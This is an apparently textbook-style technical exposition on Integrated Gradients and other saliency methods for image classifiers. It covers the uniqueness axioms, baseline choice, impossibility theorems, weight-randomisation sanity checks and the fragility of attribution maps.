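The expressions inside the outer ReLUs of f and g differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are 0, so f and g are the same function. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 of this rise to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for f, but 2 and −1 for g. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both because it uses only the function's slopes.

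### Why a straight line?

IG adds up slopes along a straight line, but other paths from the baseline to the image also give scores with the right total. For a path γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, the score of feature i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ] × γᵢ′(t) dt

A path method scores each feature by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to that feature by the speed at which the feature is changing, and adding up the result along a path. For F = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 3), the straight line gives 1.5 to each feature. Raising x₁ first gives 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, because raising x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0. The opposite order gives 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

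Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line in two steps. They first cite Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about dividing the cost of a shared project among its participants, and conclude from it that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They then argue that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. At some point on a bent path, one feature has covered more of its range than another, so the two get different scores for some function that treats them alike. For example, if F = x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1), the path x₁ = t, x₂ = t² gives x₁ a score of 1/3 and x₂ a score of 2/3, although the two features are interchangeable.

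Both steps are overstated. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that no participant pays a negative share. A class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and attribution scores can be negative, so the theorem does not apply to image attribution. They show that attribution along paths that double back also satisfies the four axioms.

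The function x₁x₂ again provides an example. Suppose the path goes once round the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to the input (1, 1). The feature x₁ falls from 1 to 0 while x₂ is 1, which contributes −1 to its score, and it rises only while x₂ is 0, which contributes nothing. The scores are therefore −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, but x₁ has a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output on the square.

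To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their image values. They prove that, for smooth functions, the methods satisfying this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose paths never double back. They extend the result to ReLU networks under a technical condition. They also find the same gap in two later uniqueness proofs and repair both with the same axiom.

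That leaves a family of methods, and symmetry does not narrow it to one. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Lerma and Lucas (2021) with pointing out that other single-path methods satisfy every axiom. This is possible because symmetry applies only to features with equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. Suppose the baseline is zero, features with a final value of 2 or less grow in proportion to t, and larger ones grow in proportion to t². Features with equal values always move together, so symmetry holds. For the function x₁x₂ with input (1, 3), this path gives scores of 1 and 2, while IG gives 1.5 and 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues separately justify the straight line as the simplest path.

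### Two answers that satisfy the same axioms

An average over several paths can also satisfy all six axioms. The Shapley–Shubik method changes the features one at a time from their baseline values to their image values, records how much each change adds to the output, and averages these amounts over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with IG on the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3).

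On the straight line the features are α and 3α, so x₁ is always the smaller. The output therefore has slope 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, and the IG scores are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 0 = 0. Shapley–Shubik averages over the two orders in which the features can be raised. Raising x₁ first leaves the minimum at 0, and raising x₂ afterwards brings it to 1, so x₂ receives the whole increase. In the other order x₁ receives it, so each feature scores 1/2 on average.

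Both pairs of scores add up to 1. IG credits the feature that limits the output, while Shapley–Shubik divides the credit equally because neither feature can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers "seems somewhat subjective", but they prefer IG for images on practical grounds. Under Shapley–Shubik, the pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be switched from baseline to image in 10,000! orders, and a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The method also runs the network on mixtures of image and baseline pixels that may look like nothing in the training data.

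A small change in the input can change IG's scores abruptly. For min(x₁, x₂), IG gives x₁ all the credit at (1, 1.01) and none at (1.01, 1), while Shapley–Shubik gives it close to 1/2 in both cases. ReLU networks can contain this function, since min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG scores can jump in this way when a network contains ReLU or maximum operations. They also prove a limit on how much the scores can change for functions whose slopes change gradually. If no slope with respect to feature i is steeper than M, the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and the feature has a range of r, then moving the image by a distance d changes the feature's score by at most (M + rL/2) × d.

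The choice of path makes a measurable difference on photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares path methods by DiffID, a removal score that is higher when restoring the top-scored pixels quickly raises the network's confidence and deleting them quickly lowers it. On ImageNet with an 18-layer ResNet, IG scored 0.159, Guided IG 0.251 and Blur IG 0.312. The paper's own method, whose path adds the picture's dominant structure before its fine detail, scored 0.342. As path methods, all four satisfy completeness, so that property can't be used to choose between them. According to the paper, neither its own path nor IG's straight line is guaranteed to give faithful attributions.

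### Pixels that match the baseline

A black object can disappear from an IG map made with a black baseline, because if xᵢ = x′ᵢ, then IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope) = 0. In an example from Lundstrom and colleagues, a network identifies a blackbird, but the bird's black feathers score zero however much the network relies on them.

Other baselines cause the same problem for different pixels. White pixels get zero attribution with a white baseline, as do areas of uniform colour when the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, because blurring leaves them unchanged.

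The zero is correct because IG explains only how the image differs from the baseline, and a black pixel does not differ from a black baseline. For example, let F = 1 − x₁ detect a dark pixel, where x₁ is 0 for black and 1 for white, and suppose the pixel is black. With a black baseline, the output does not change and the pixel's score is 0. With a white baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1 and the score is (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1.

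Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a class score near zero and contains no signal. The second condition is necessary because a photograph of a microscope, with a tiny, carefully designed change, can score zero for "elephant". With this photograph as the baseline for an elephant image, the map would also reflect the microscope. They choose a black image for object recognition, but they note that an image of pure noise also contains no objects.

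Black is not a neutral input for every network. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue for a zero baseline because, they say, people implicitly compare a picture with black when they describe it. But they also show that DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects, still produces boxes and class scores when its input is completely black. Attribution scores computed from a black baseline then explain the difference from those outputs, rather than from an output with no detections.

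Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, instead define the absence of information by the network's output, as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method changes the image step by step to bring the prediction closer to this reference, then adds up gradients along the path. The user no longer has to choose a baseline image, but has to set limits on the size of each step. Completeness holds relative to whatever image the path reaches. The microscope example also applies here, because an image can have an uninformative prediction and still contain a recognisable object.

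### Shifting the pixel values

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed that recoding an image can change its IG map without changing anything the network computes. They add a constant m to every input, so that x becomes x + m, and correct the biases of the first layer to compensate. A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b computes w·x + b. If its new bias is b − w·m, it computes

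w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

Every later layer therefore receives the same values as before, and the outputs and gradients are identical.

They tested this on a small network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3 percent accuracy. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 0 in the other. The plain gradient gave the same map for both versions, but IG with a baseline of all zeros gave different maps.

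For a network with one input, F(x) = 2x, a white pixel has the value 1 and an IG score of 2 against a zero baseline. After a shift of −1, the white pixel has the value 0, and the function corrected to keep the same output is 2x + 2. The pixel's IG score against a zero baseline is now 0. The zero baseline represents black before the shift and white after it, so the two maps measure the change in output from different starting colors.

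One reply is that the baseline should shift too. With x′ + m as the baseline, the input multiplier is (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′ and the slopes along the path are the same, so the scores do not change. In the example, the black baseline becomes −1, and the score is again 2. Lundstrom and colleagues list this property as an axiom, affine scale invariance, which IG satisfies. It requires the scores to stay the same when a feature is shifted or rescaled in the image, the baseline and the function together.

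Kindermans and colleagues partly concede the point. They found that the two maps agree if the baseline is a uniform image set to the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both versions. This rule failed when they used a chequered pattern as the added constant. Black plus the pattern is not a uniform image, so the uniform baseline no longer matched the shift, and the chequers appeared in the IG map. Adding the same chequers to the baseline would have removed them from the map.

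Their experiment therefore exposes a practical danger rather than an inconsistency in IG. A program that uses zeros as the baseline may be using black, white or an average colour, depending on how the images were prepared.

### How much the baseline matters, and averaging over several

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, from May 2026, measures the baseline's effect with the 18-layer ResNet on 500 ImageNet photographs. The values are DiffID scores, so higher is better.

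| Method | Zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred image nearly doubled IG's score. Guided IG clearly beats IG with a zero baseline but loses to it with a blurred one, so comparing methods at a single baseline can be misleading. The table does not prove that blur is the right baseline, because a removal test also has to replace deleted pixels with something and may favour a baseline that resembles the replacement.

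A common remedy is to compute IG from several baselines and average the maps. One tutorial that Lundstrom and colleagues cite averages a black and a white baseline, and Expected Gradients draws its baselines from the training images. For a random baseline X′, completeness becomes

Σᵢ scoreᵢ = F(x) − E[F(X′)]

where E[F(X′)] is the average output over the baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the averaged method satisfies counterparts of the other axioms as well.

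Averaging the scores from black and white baselines gives the blackbird's feathers a score, which comes from the white baseline. But it may only shift the problem to mid-grey pixels. For a linear function with weights wᵢ, the IG score is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so the average score is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the average baseline value. Averaging over black and white is then the same as using a mid-grey baseline, which gives mid-grey pixels a score of zero. In a real network, the gradients differ between the two paths, so the scores for these pixels don't cancel exactly.

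The user also still has to choose the baselines. With training images as baselines, the scores describe how a photograph differs from a typical one in the collection, so they change if the collection contains more dogs. Some fields have a natural comparison group. Martino and Tschiatschek mention work in particle physics in which baselines averaged over background events gave more meaningful scores than a baseline of zero. They also mention proposals to weight baselines by suitability, but these require a definition of suitability.

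Kamalov and colleagues avoid needing a separate collection of baselines by drawing them from the straight line between the original baseline and the image. They prove that averaging over these baselines is the same as computing IG once with a weight on each slope. If every point on the line is equally likely, the weight at α is α, so slopes near the original baseline contribute little. They also prove that this weighting reduces the variance from random noise in the gradients to a third.

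The weighting removes signal as well as noise. For the one-input network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is nonzero only in the first half of the path, so the score falls from 1 to 2 × ∫₀^½ α dα = 0.25. Reducing the variance to a third reduces the typical error by a factor of only 1.7, but the score here shrinks by a factor of 4. Image classifiers often saturate in the same way. The original baseline still matters, because a pixel that matches it keeps a score of zero.

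In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such choices and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They ask researchers to report the reference and the path with every map.

### An impossibility theorem

Even after a user has chosen a baseline, a pixel's score does not reliably show how the network's output would change if that pixel changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score does not guarantee that brightening the pixel would raise the output, and that a score of zero does not guarantee that changing the pixel would have no effect.

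Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Linearity here means that if a function is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The baseline may be a single image or a distribution, so averaging over baselines does not avoid the theorem. The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of the image that the user asks about. A black baseline meets this condition for any pixel that is clearly brighter than black.

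The theorem also requires a class of possible models rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the image and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because most attribution methods describe them correctly.

The questions are about how the output responds when one feature changes by at most some amount δ and the others stay fixed. One is whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output, which matters to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Another is whether the output changes at all, which matters to someone checking whether a network uses the watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so summing the scores in a block of pixels does not avoid it.

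Suppose a user decides from the scores alone whether a model rises or falls near the image. Let p be the success rate on the hardest rising model and q the success rate on the hardest falling one. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin gives p = q = 1/2, which reaches this limit. A rule that recognises every rising model at least 90 percent of the time must succeed 10 percent of the time or less on some falling model. In this sense, the scores are no better than random guessing. The theorem gives the worst case over a class of models, and does not imply that IG is wrong half the time on the networks people train.

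Two functions of one feature show why the scores are uninformative. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.75)

The function g rises with slope 2 until x = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls with slope −2. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With only one feature, completeness means that the feature's score must equal the whole change in output. Every complete method therefore gives the feature a score of 1 for both functions, even though f rises and g falls within 0.2 of the input.

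Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. The function x − 8 ReLU(0.5 − x) is identical to f above x = 0.5, but its output at the baseline is −4, so its score is 5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the image and any score, some model in the class has both. Completeness makes the scores depend on the output at the baseline, and a network's output at a black image can be almost anything without affecting how it responds near a photograph.

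A score of zero can also be misleading. For the function x₂ − x₂², with baseline 0 and input 1, the IG score is 0, but the slope at the input is −1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. A near-zero score from a complete and linear method cannot support that inference by itself.

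The plain gradient does better on this kind of question if the neighbourhood is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can then separate sensitive from insensitive features perfectly, while IG is still subject to the limit. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is saturated at x = 2, so small changes to x have no effect, and the gradient is correctly 0. Sundararajan and colleagues rejected the gradient because it is 0 in such cases even though the output has risen from its baseline value. IG's score of 1 correctly accounts for that rise.

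IG satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from its scores. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

### Trained networks

The worst case would matter little if training never produced functions like g, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five sets of tabular data and three sets of small images: handwritten digits, items of clothing, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks on each set and computed attributions for 20 test examples. To find the true behaviour, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and ran the network on 20 altered copies. They then checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the effect and whether it was large.

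IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on several of the tabular datasets, but on images all the methods were close to random.

The image results show that IG scores for single pixels predicted the effects of small changes poorly in these networks, but they do not show that completeness was the cause, since the gradient did no better. Changing one pixel by 10 percent usually has a tiny effect, which may be hard for any method to predict. Bilodeau and colleagues also computed IG with only 20 steps, which is too few for a large ImageNet classifier but may be enough for networks this small.

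### Questions that the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the user knows nothing about the model except its class and the scores. More knowledge, such as a proof that a certain training procedure never produces functions like g, could make the scores informative. Bilodeau and colleagues note that a limit on the function's steepness is not enough.

The theorem also doesn't affect IG's original guarantee that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, so they can still help explain that difference. But a feature's score may not equal the effect of removing that feature. For the function x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), resetting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 3, but the IG score of x₁ is 1.5.

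Many questions about local behaviour have a direct answer, because the user can change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple test of whether a network reacts to a feature. It tries n random values of the feature within δ of the original and reports a reaction if the output moves noticeably at any of them. The test never raises a false alarm. If the output can change at a rate of at most L, and a change of size ε counts as a reaction, the test detects a sensitive feature with a probability of at least

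1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect it at least 92 percent of the time.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark and the same values, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs, which is as many forward passes as 100 IG maps take at 200 steps each.

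More specific questions need far fewer runs. Testing whether painting over the watermark changes the diagnosis takes two runs per image, one with the watermark and one without. For 50,000 images that is 100,000 forward passes, far fewer than IG needs. The result applies only to that way of painting over the watermark, but the user observes the network's behaviour directly instead of inferring it from scores. An IG map can still suggest which region to paint over.

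### Does the theorem apply at a layer?

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues can also apply to coarse maps computed at a late layer. In the notation of Lundstrom and colleagues, F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes the layer's activations and layer attribution explains only G. If the method is complete and linear, and the possible functions G form a rich enough class, the theorem applies to questions about changing an activation.

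Whether the proofs' limits apply depends on the layer. In a ResNet, G is linear for the logit at the last convolutional stage, and linear models are exempt. Each activation's score is its weight times its change from the baseline, so a user can work out exactly how the logit responds to that activation. Earlier layers are not exempt, because several nonlinear layers follow them. The last convolutional layer of a VGG network is not exempt either, because further ReLU layers come between it and the class scores.

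Even for a ResNet, the exemption does not cover the finished map. Summing scores across channels can cancel a 5 against a −5 and leave a cell blank, although the logit depends on both activations.

The exemption does not cover questions about pixels either. The layer scores depend on G and on the activations for two images, the baseline and the photograph, but not on how H responds to other images. Suppose the two functions from the example of opposite slopes, f(x) = x and g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.75), are two versions of H, and G passes its input on unchanged. In both networks, the single activation goes from 0 to 1 and has a score of 1. Brightening the pixel still raises the output of one network and lowers that of the other. The nonlinearity that makes pixel scores hard to interpret is now in H, and the layer map does not show it.

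Layer attribution also loses one of the original guarantees, because its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function. The two networks for which DeepLIFT gave different attributions compute the same function with different hidden activations. IG at their first hidden layer starts from activations of (0, 0) in both, but ends at (3, 1) in one and (2, 1) in the other. It gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. IG at the pixels gives the same scores for both networks.

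Grad-CAM is not complete in general, so the theorem often does not cover it. A method outside the theorem may still do no better than guessing, so this is not evidence in Grad-CAM's favour.

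## Experiments that change the network or the image

Proofs about Integrated Gradients (IG) hold for trained and untrained networks alike, so they can't show how much a particular map depends on what a network has learned. An experiment can test this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and computing the map again. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this for IG, Grad-CAM and several other methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a map that stays the same after the weights are replaced can't help someone find faults in the network.

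### Randomising the weights

In their main test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the last layer and continuing until the whole network was random. They computed a map at every stage and compared it with the original map. For InceptionV3 on ImageNet, there were 17 stages. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

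They compared the maps by eye and with four measures. Two are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which sorts the pixels by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. One version uses the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The other two measures treat the maps as pictures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows, and a measure based on histograms of gradients compares the directions of edges. As a check, the researchers compared IG maps with random noise, and all four measures were below 0.005.

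The results for IG conflicted. Its map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the junco's shape after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The absolute rank correlation and both picture measures also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed at any stage. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test and that guided backpropagation fails it, but they put IG in neither group.

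In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images. They reached more than 95 percent accuracy on those images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Their IG maps still showed the digits clearly, although many scores had changed sign, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations. Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected.

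The input multiplier, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the IG formula, accounts for much of this. For a linear function w·x and a black baseline, each IG score is wᵢxᵢ. If the weights are random, the map is the picture multiplied by noise, and a viewer still recognises the picture. (The derivation in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives half this value, which completeness rules out, but the slip does not affect the argument.)

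Convolution can add outlines even without the multiplier. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter outputs around it are positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient changes only where the image has an edge. Even untrained, such a network therefore produces gradient maps that resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that involves no model.

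### Black pixels, signs and the input multiplier

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper that preceded the full study, had compared only absolute values. It concluded that random and trained networks give similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied with an analysis of the IG maps for MNIST. (Both had helped to invent IG.)

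Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline these pixels score zero under any network, so two maps of the same digit agree on them automatically. The effect on the rank correlation is large. If a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the expected correlation for a large image is

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

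The correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 percent are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same in a simulation, with a correlation above 0.8 when half the pixels were zero. The correlations for MNIST would therefore have been high whatever the networks had learned.

Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels and repeated the randomisation test on 50 images. The absolute rank correlation now dropped sharply when the output layer was randomised, but it levelled off at about 0.4, again because of the input multiplier. Suppose one pixel has an intensity of 1 and another 0.1, and random slopes lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The dim pixel's absolute score can never exceed 0.1, while the bright pixel's score exceeds 0.1 nine times out of ten. Two maps with unrelated slopes will therefore usually both rank the bright pixel higher. When they multiplied the MNIST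 images by pairs of random vectors, they found an average correlation of 0.424, close to the level the real maps had reached.

With signed scores, the correlation fell to 0.0. Each random slope is as likely to be negative as positive, so a bright pixel may have one of the highest scores in one map and one of the lowest in the other. A display of absolute values shows both as equally bright. When Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative scores separately, the trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes of a digit, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. The sum of the scores also approached zero as randomization removed what the network had learned, but stretching every map to the same brightness range hides this change.

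Their points about signs and the multiplier apply to the junco, but their point about black pixels does not, because few pixels in a photograph match the baseline exactly. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the multiplier separately by computing IG on an Inception network with and without it. Without the multiplier, SSIM after randomisation was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third layer onwards. The signed rank correlation was near zero for both versions once the last layer was randomised.

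The problem largely disappeared when the researchers tested text. A BERT language model that classifies film reviews receives each word as a list of numbers, and they summed the IG scores over each list. Positive and negative scores cancelled, leaving no trace of the input's structure, and the maps changed with the weights in both versions.

IG therefore depends on the weights, because changing them scrambles the signs of its attributions and changes their total. But the experiments do show that visual inspection is a poor way to judge IG maps. A viewer who sees a bird in an absolute-value map learns only that the photograph contains a bird, which is true regardless of the network.

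Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier. Without it, each score is the average slope along the path. In the earlier example of x₁x₂, the average slopes of 1.5 and 0.5 add up to 2, while the output rises by 3. Dropping the multiplier therefore gives up completeness, but it lets a black pixel have a nonzero score.

Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed another remedy in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. They multiply the gradient by the input for every class and keep a pixel only if the chosen class has the highest positive or the lowest negative score there. In a random network no class has an advantage, so they estimate that each pixel has about a 1 in k chance of being kept when there are k classes. With 1,000 classes the map becomes almost blank, as they observed on VGG-19 when they randomised any layer. In a trained network the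 chosen class has a much larger logit than the others, so its scores are larger and more pixels are kept.

The filter needs a gradient for each class. For IG with 200 steps and 1,000 classes, that would take 200,000 backward passes per image. Passing the randomization test is also little evidence that the filter keeps the right pixels, since a rule that blanks the map for a random network is almost guaranteed to pass.

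### Disputes over the randomisation test

Two later papers question what the test measures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in an MNIST image, and that ImageNet photographs often have one object in the centre. Even a random network may respond mainly to that object. A correct map for the random network would then resemble a correct map for the trained one, and the similarity would not indicate a flaw in the attribution method.

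Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, each picture joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, from two different groups of classes. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group. A ResNet trained on these pairs reached about 77 percent accuracy. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both halves. This held for the plain gradient and for guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

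They did not test IG, but the argument applies to it. It doesn't make the maps more useful in practice, though, because someone with a photograph of a single bird still cannot tell a trained network from a random one by looking at the map, whether the method or the photograph causes the problem.

Guided backpropagation does badly in the randomisation test. But when Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) covered high-scoring parts of images with blurred patches, it predicted the drop in the network's output better than the plain gradient or IG. Their paper, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, gives two reasons for the mismatch.

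The first concerns noise. For a window in which map A has variance σ²_A, map B has variance σ²_B, and the two have covariance σ_AB, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ²_A + σ²_B + C)

where C is a small constant. A low SSIM after randomisation counts as a good result, and the factor is close to zero whenever the covariance is zero. Pure noise has zero covariance with everything, so a method that returned random numbers would do extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave partly like noise, and Binder and colleagues argue that this helps gradient methods in the test, IG to a lesser degree than the plain gradient. The signed rank correlation has the same weakness. A value of zero shows that IG's map changed with the weights, but a map of random numbers would also give zero.

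The same factor probably explains why Grad-CAM's SSIM on InceptionV3 was among the highest of all the methods, alongside guided backpropagation, even though Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing. They computed SSIM in windows five pixels wide. An enlarged Grad-CAM map hardly varies over so few pixels, so both variances are close to zero and the factor is close to C/C, or 1, even if the maps differ. Grad-CAM does have an advantage when people judge by eye, because its grid of a few dozen cells is too coarse to show the outline of a bird, which a viewer could mistake for an explanation. The activations in Grad-CAM multiply the weights much as the pixels multiply the slopes in IG, and at the first stages of the test the activations still come from trained layers.

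The second reason is that a partly random network keeps some of its old behaviour. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past each group of layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their earlier values, so a faithful map ought to have stayed similar. If an early layer does not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever the later layers do.

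Large activations tend to dominate a neuron's input even when the weights are random. If a neuron receives two groups of activations of the same size, one ten times as strong as the other, the weaker group has about a 3 percent chance of contributing more than the stronger one, according to a formula that Binder and colleagues derive.

They accept that a map should change when the model changes, but they want researchers to use the test only for a yes-or-no answer, not to rank the methods that pass. By that standard, IG passes with signed scores, and how it compares with Grad-CAM remains open. Adebayo and colleagues had themselves hoped that their work would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

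### Small changes to the image

Other experiments leave the network alone and change the image in ways people can hardly see. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) compared the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and IG (with 100 steps) on 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. In the simplest test, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The predicted class stayed the same, but for all three methods, on average fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still among the top 1,000.

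They also searched for the most damaging changes of the same size, adjusting each image over 300 small steps to alter its map as much as possible without changing its label. In one case, a network correctly recognised a trailer truck before and after the change, but the highest scores moved from the truck to a cloud above it. These attacks disturbed the maps far more than random noise did. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack, both on ImageNet and on the smaller images of CIFAR-10.

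A simple function shows why a deliberate change can do so much more than a random one. Let S = g(w·x), where g is a curved function. A small change δ in the image alters every slope of S by the fraction

(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

Suppose the image has 150,528 values and the weight vector w has length 1, with all weights equal in size, so each is about 1/388. Moving every value up or down by ε at random typically changes w·δ by about ε, because most of the effects cancel. Moving each value by ε in the direction of its own weight's sign changes w·δ by about 388ε. For this function, all slopes change by the same factor, so only the brightness of the map changes. A network contains many such curved units, each with its own factor, so the pattern changes too. A linear function has no curvature, so changing the image doesn't change its slopes.

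The overlap figure is a strict measure for pixel-level maps because it counts a complete miss when a high score moves to the neighbouring pixel, although a person would see no difference. In a 224 by 224 image, the top 1,000 pixels are about 2 percent of the total, so two unrelated maps would share about 2 percent of their top pixels. An overlap approaching 30 percent is therefore far above chance. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps and that the instability was local. They did not include Grad-CAM. A fair comparison with a coarse map would first require adding up the IG scores within blocks the size of the coarse map's cells.

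### Noise from the saturated part of the path

IG averages slopes over the whole path, including the long stretch near the complete photograph where the output hardly changes. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that this stretch contributes substantially to the map. For each image, they located the point where the logit had completed 90 percent of its rise and computed IG separately for the parts of the path before and after it. The two sets of scores add up to the ordinary IG map. The table gives averages over 2,500 ImageNet photographs, with 200 steps and a baseline of zero. Cosine similarity is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones.

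| Network | Position α at 90 percent of the rise | Total absolute score after that point, relative to before | Similarity of the full map to the early part | Similarity of the full map to the late part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

By completeness, the scores from the late part add up to only 10 percent of the rise, but individual scores can still be large because positive and negative ones cancel. Suppose there are four pixels and a total rise of 10. The early part might give them scores of 3, 2, 2 and 2, totaling 9, and the late part 6, −6, 6 and −5, totaling 1. The absolute values of the late scores add up to 23, about 2.5 times the early total, so the late scores largely determine how the finished map looks.

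The late scores also appear worse. Miglani and colleagues measured how much more the output falls when they delete the highest-scoring pixels than when they delete the lowest-scoring ones. On Inception-v3, the difference was 0.157 for the late part alone, 0.249 for ordinary IG and 0.284 for the early part alone. They also made small random changes to the images and recorded the largest change in the map relative to its size, which was 0.67 for the late part, 0.57 for IG and 0.53 for the early part. The order was the same on the other two networks.

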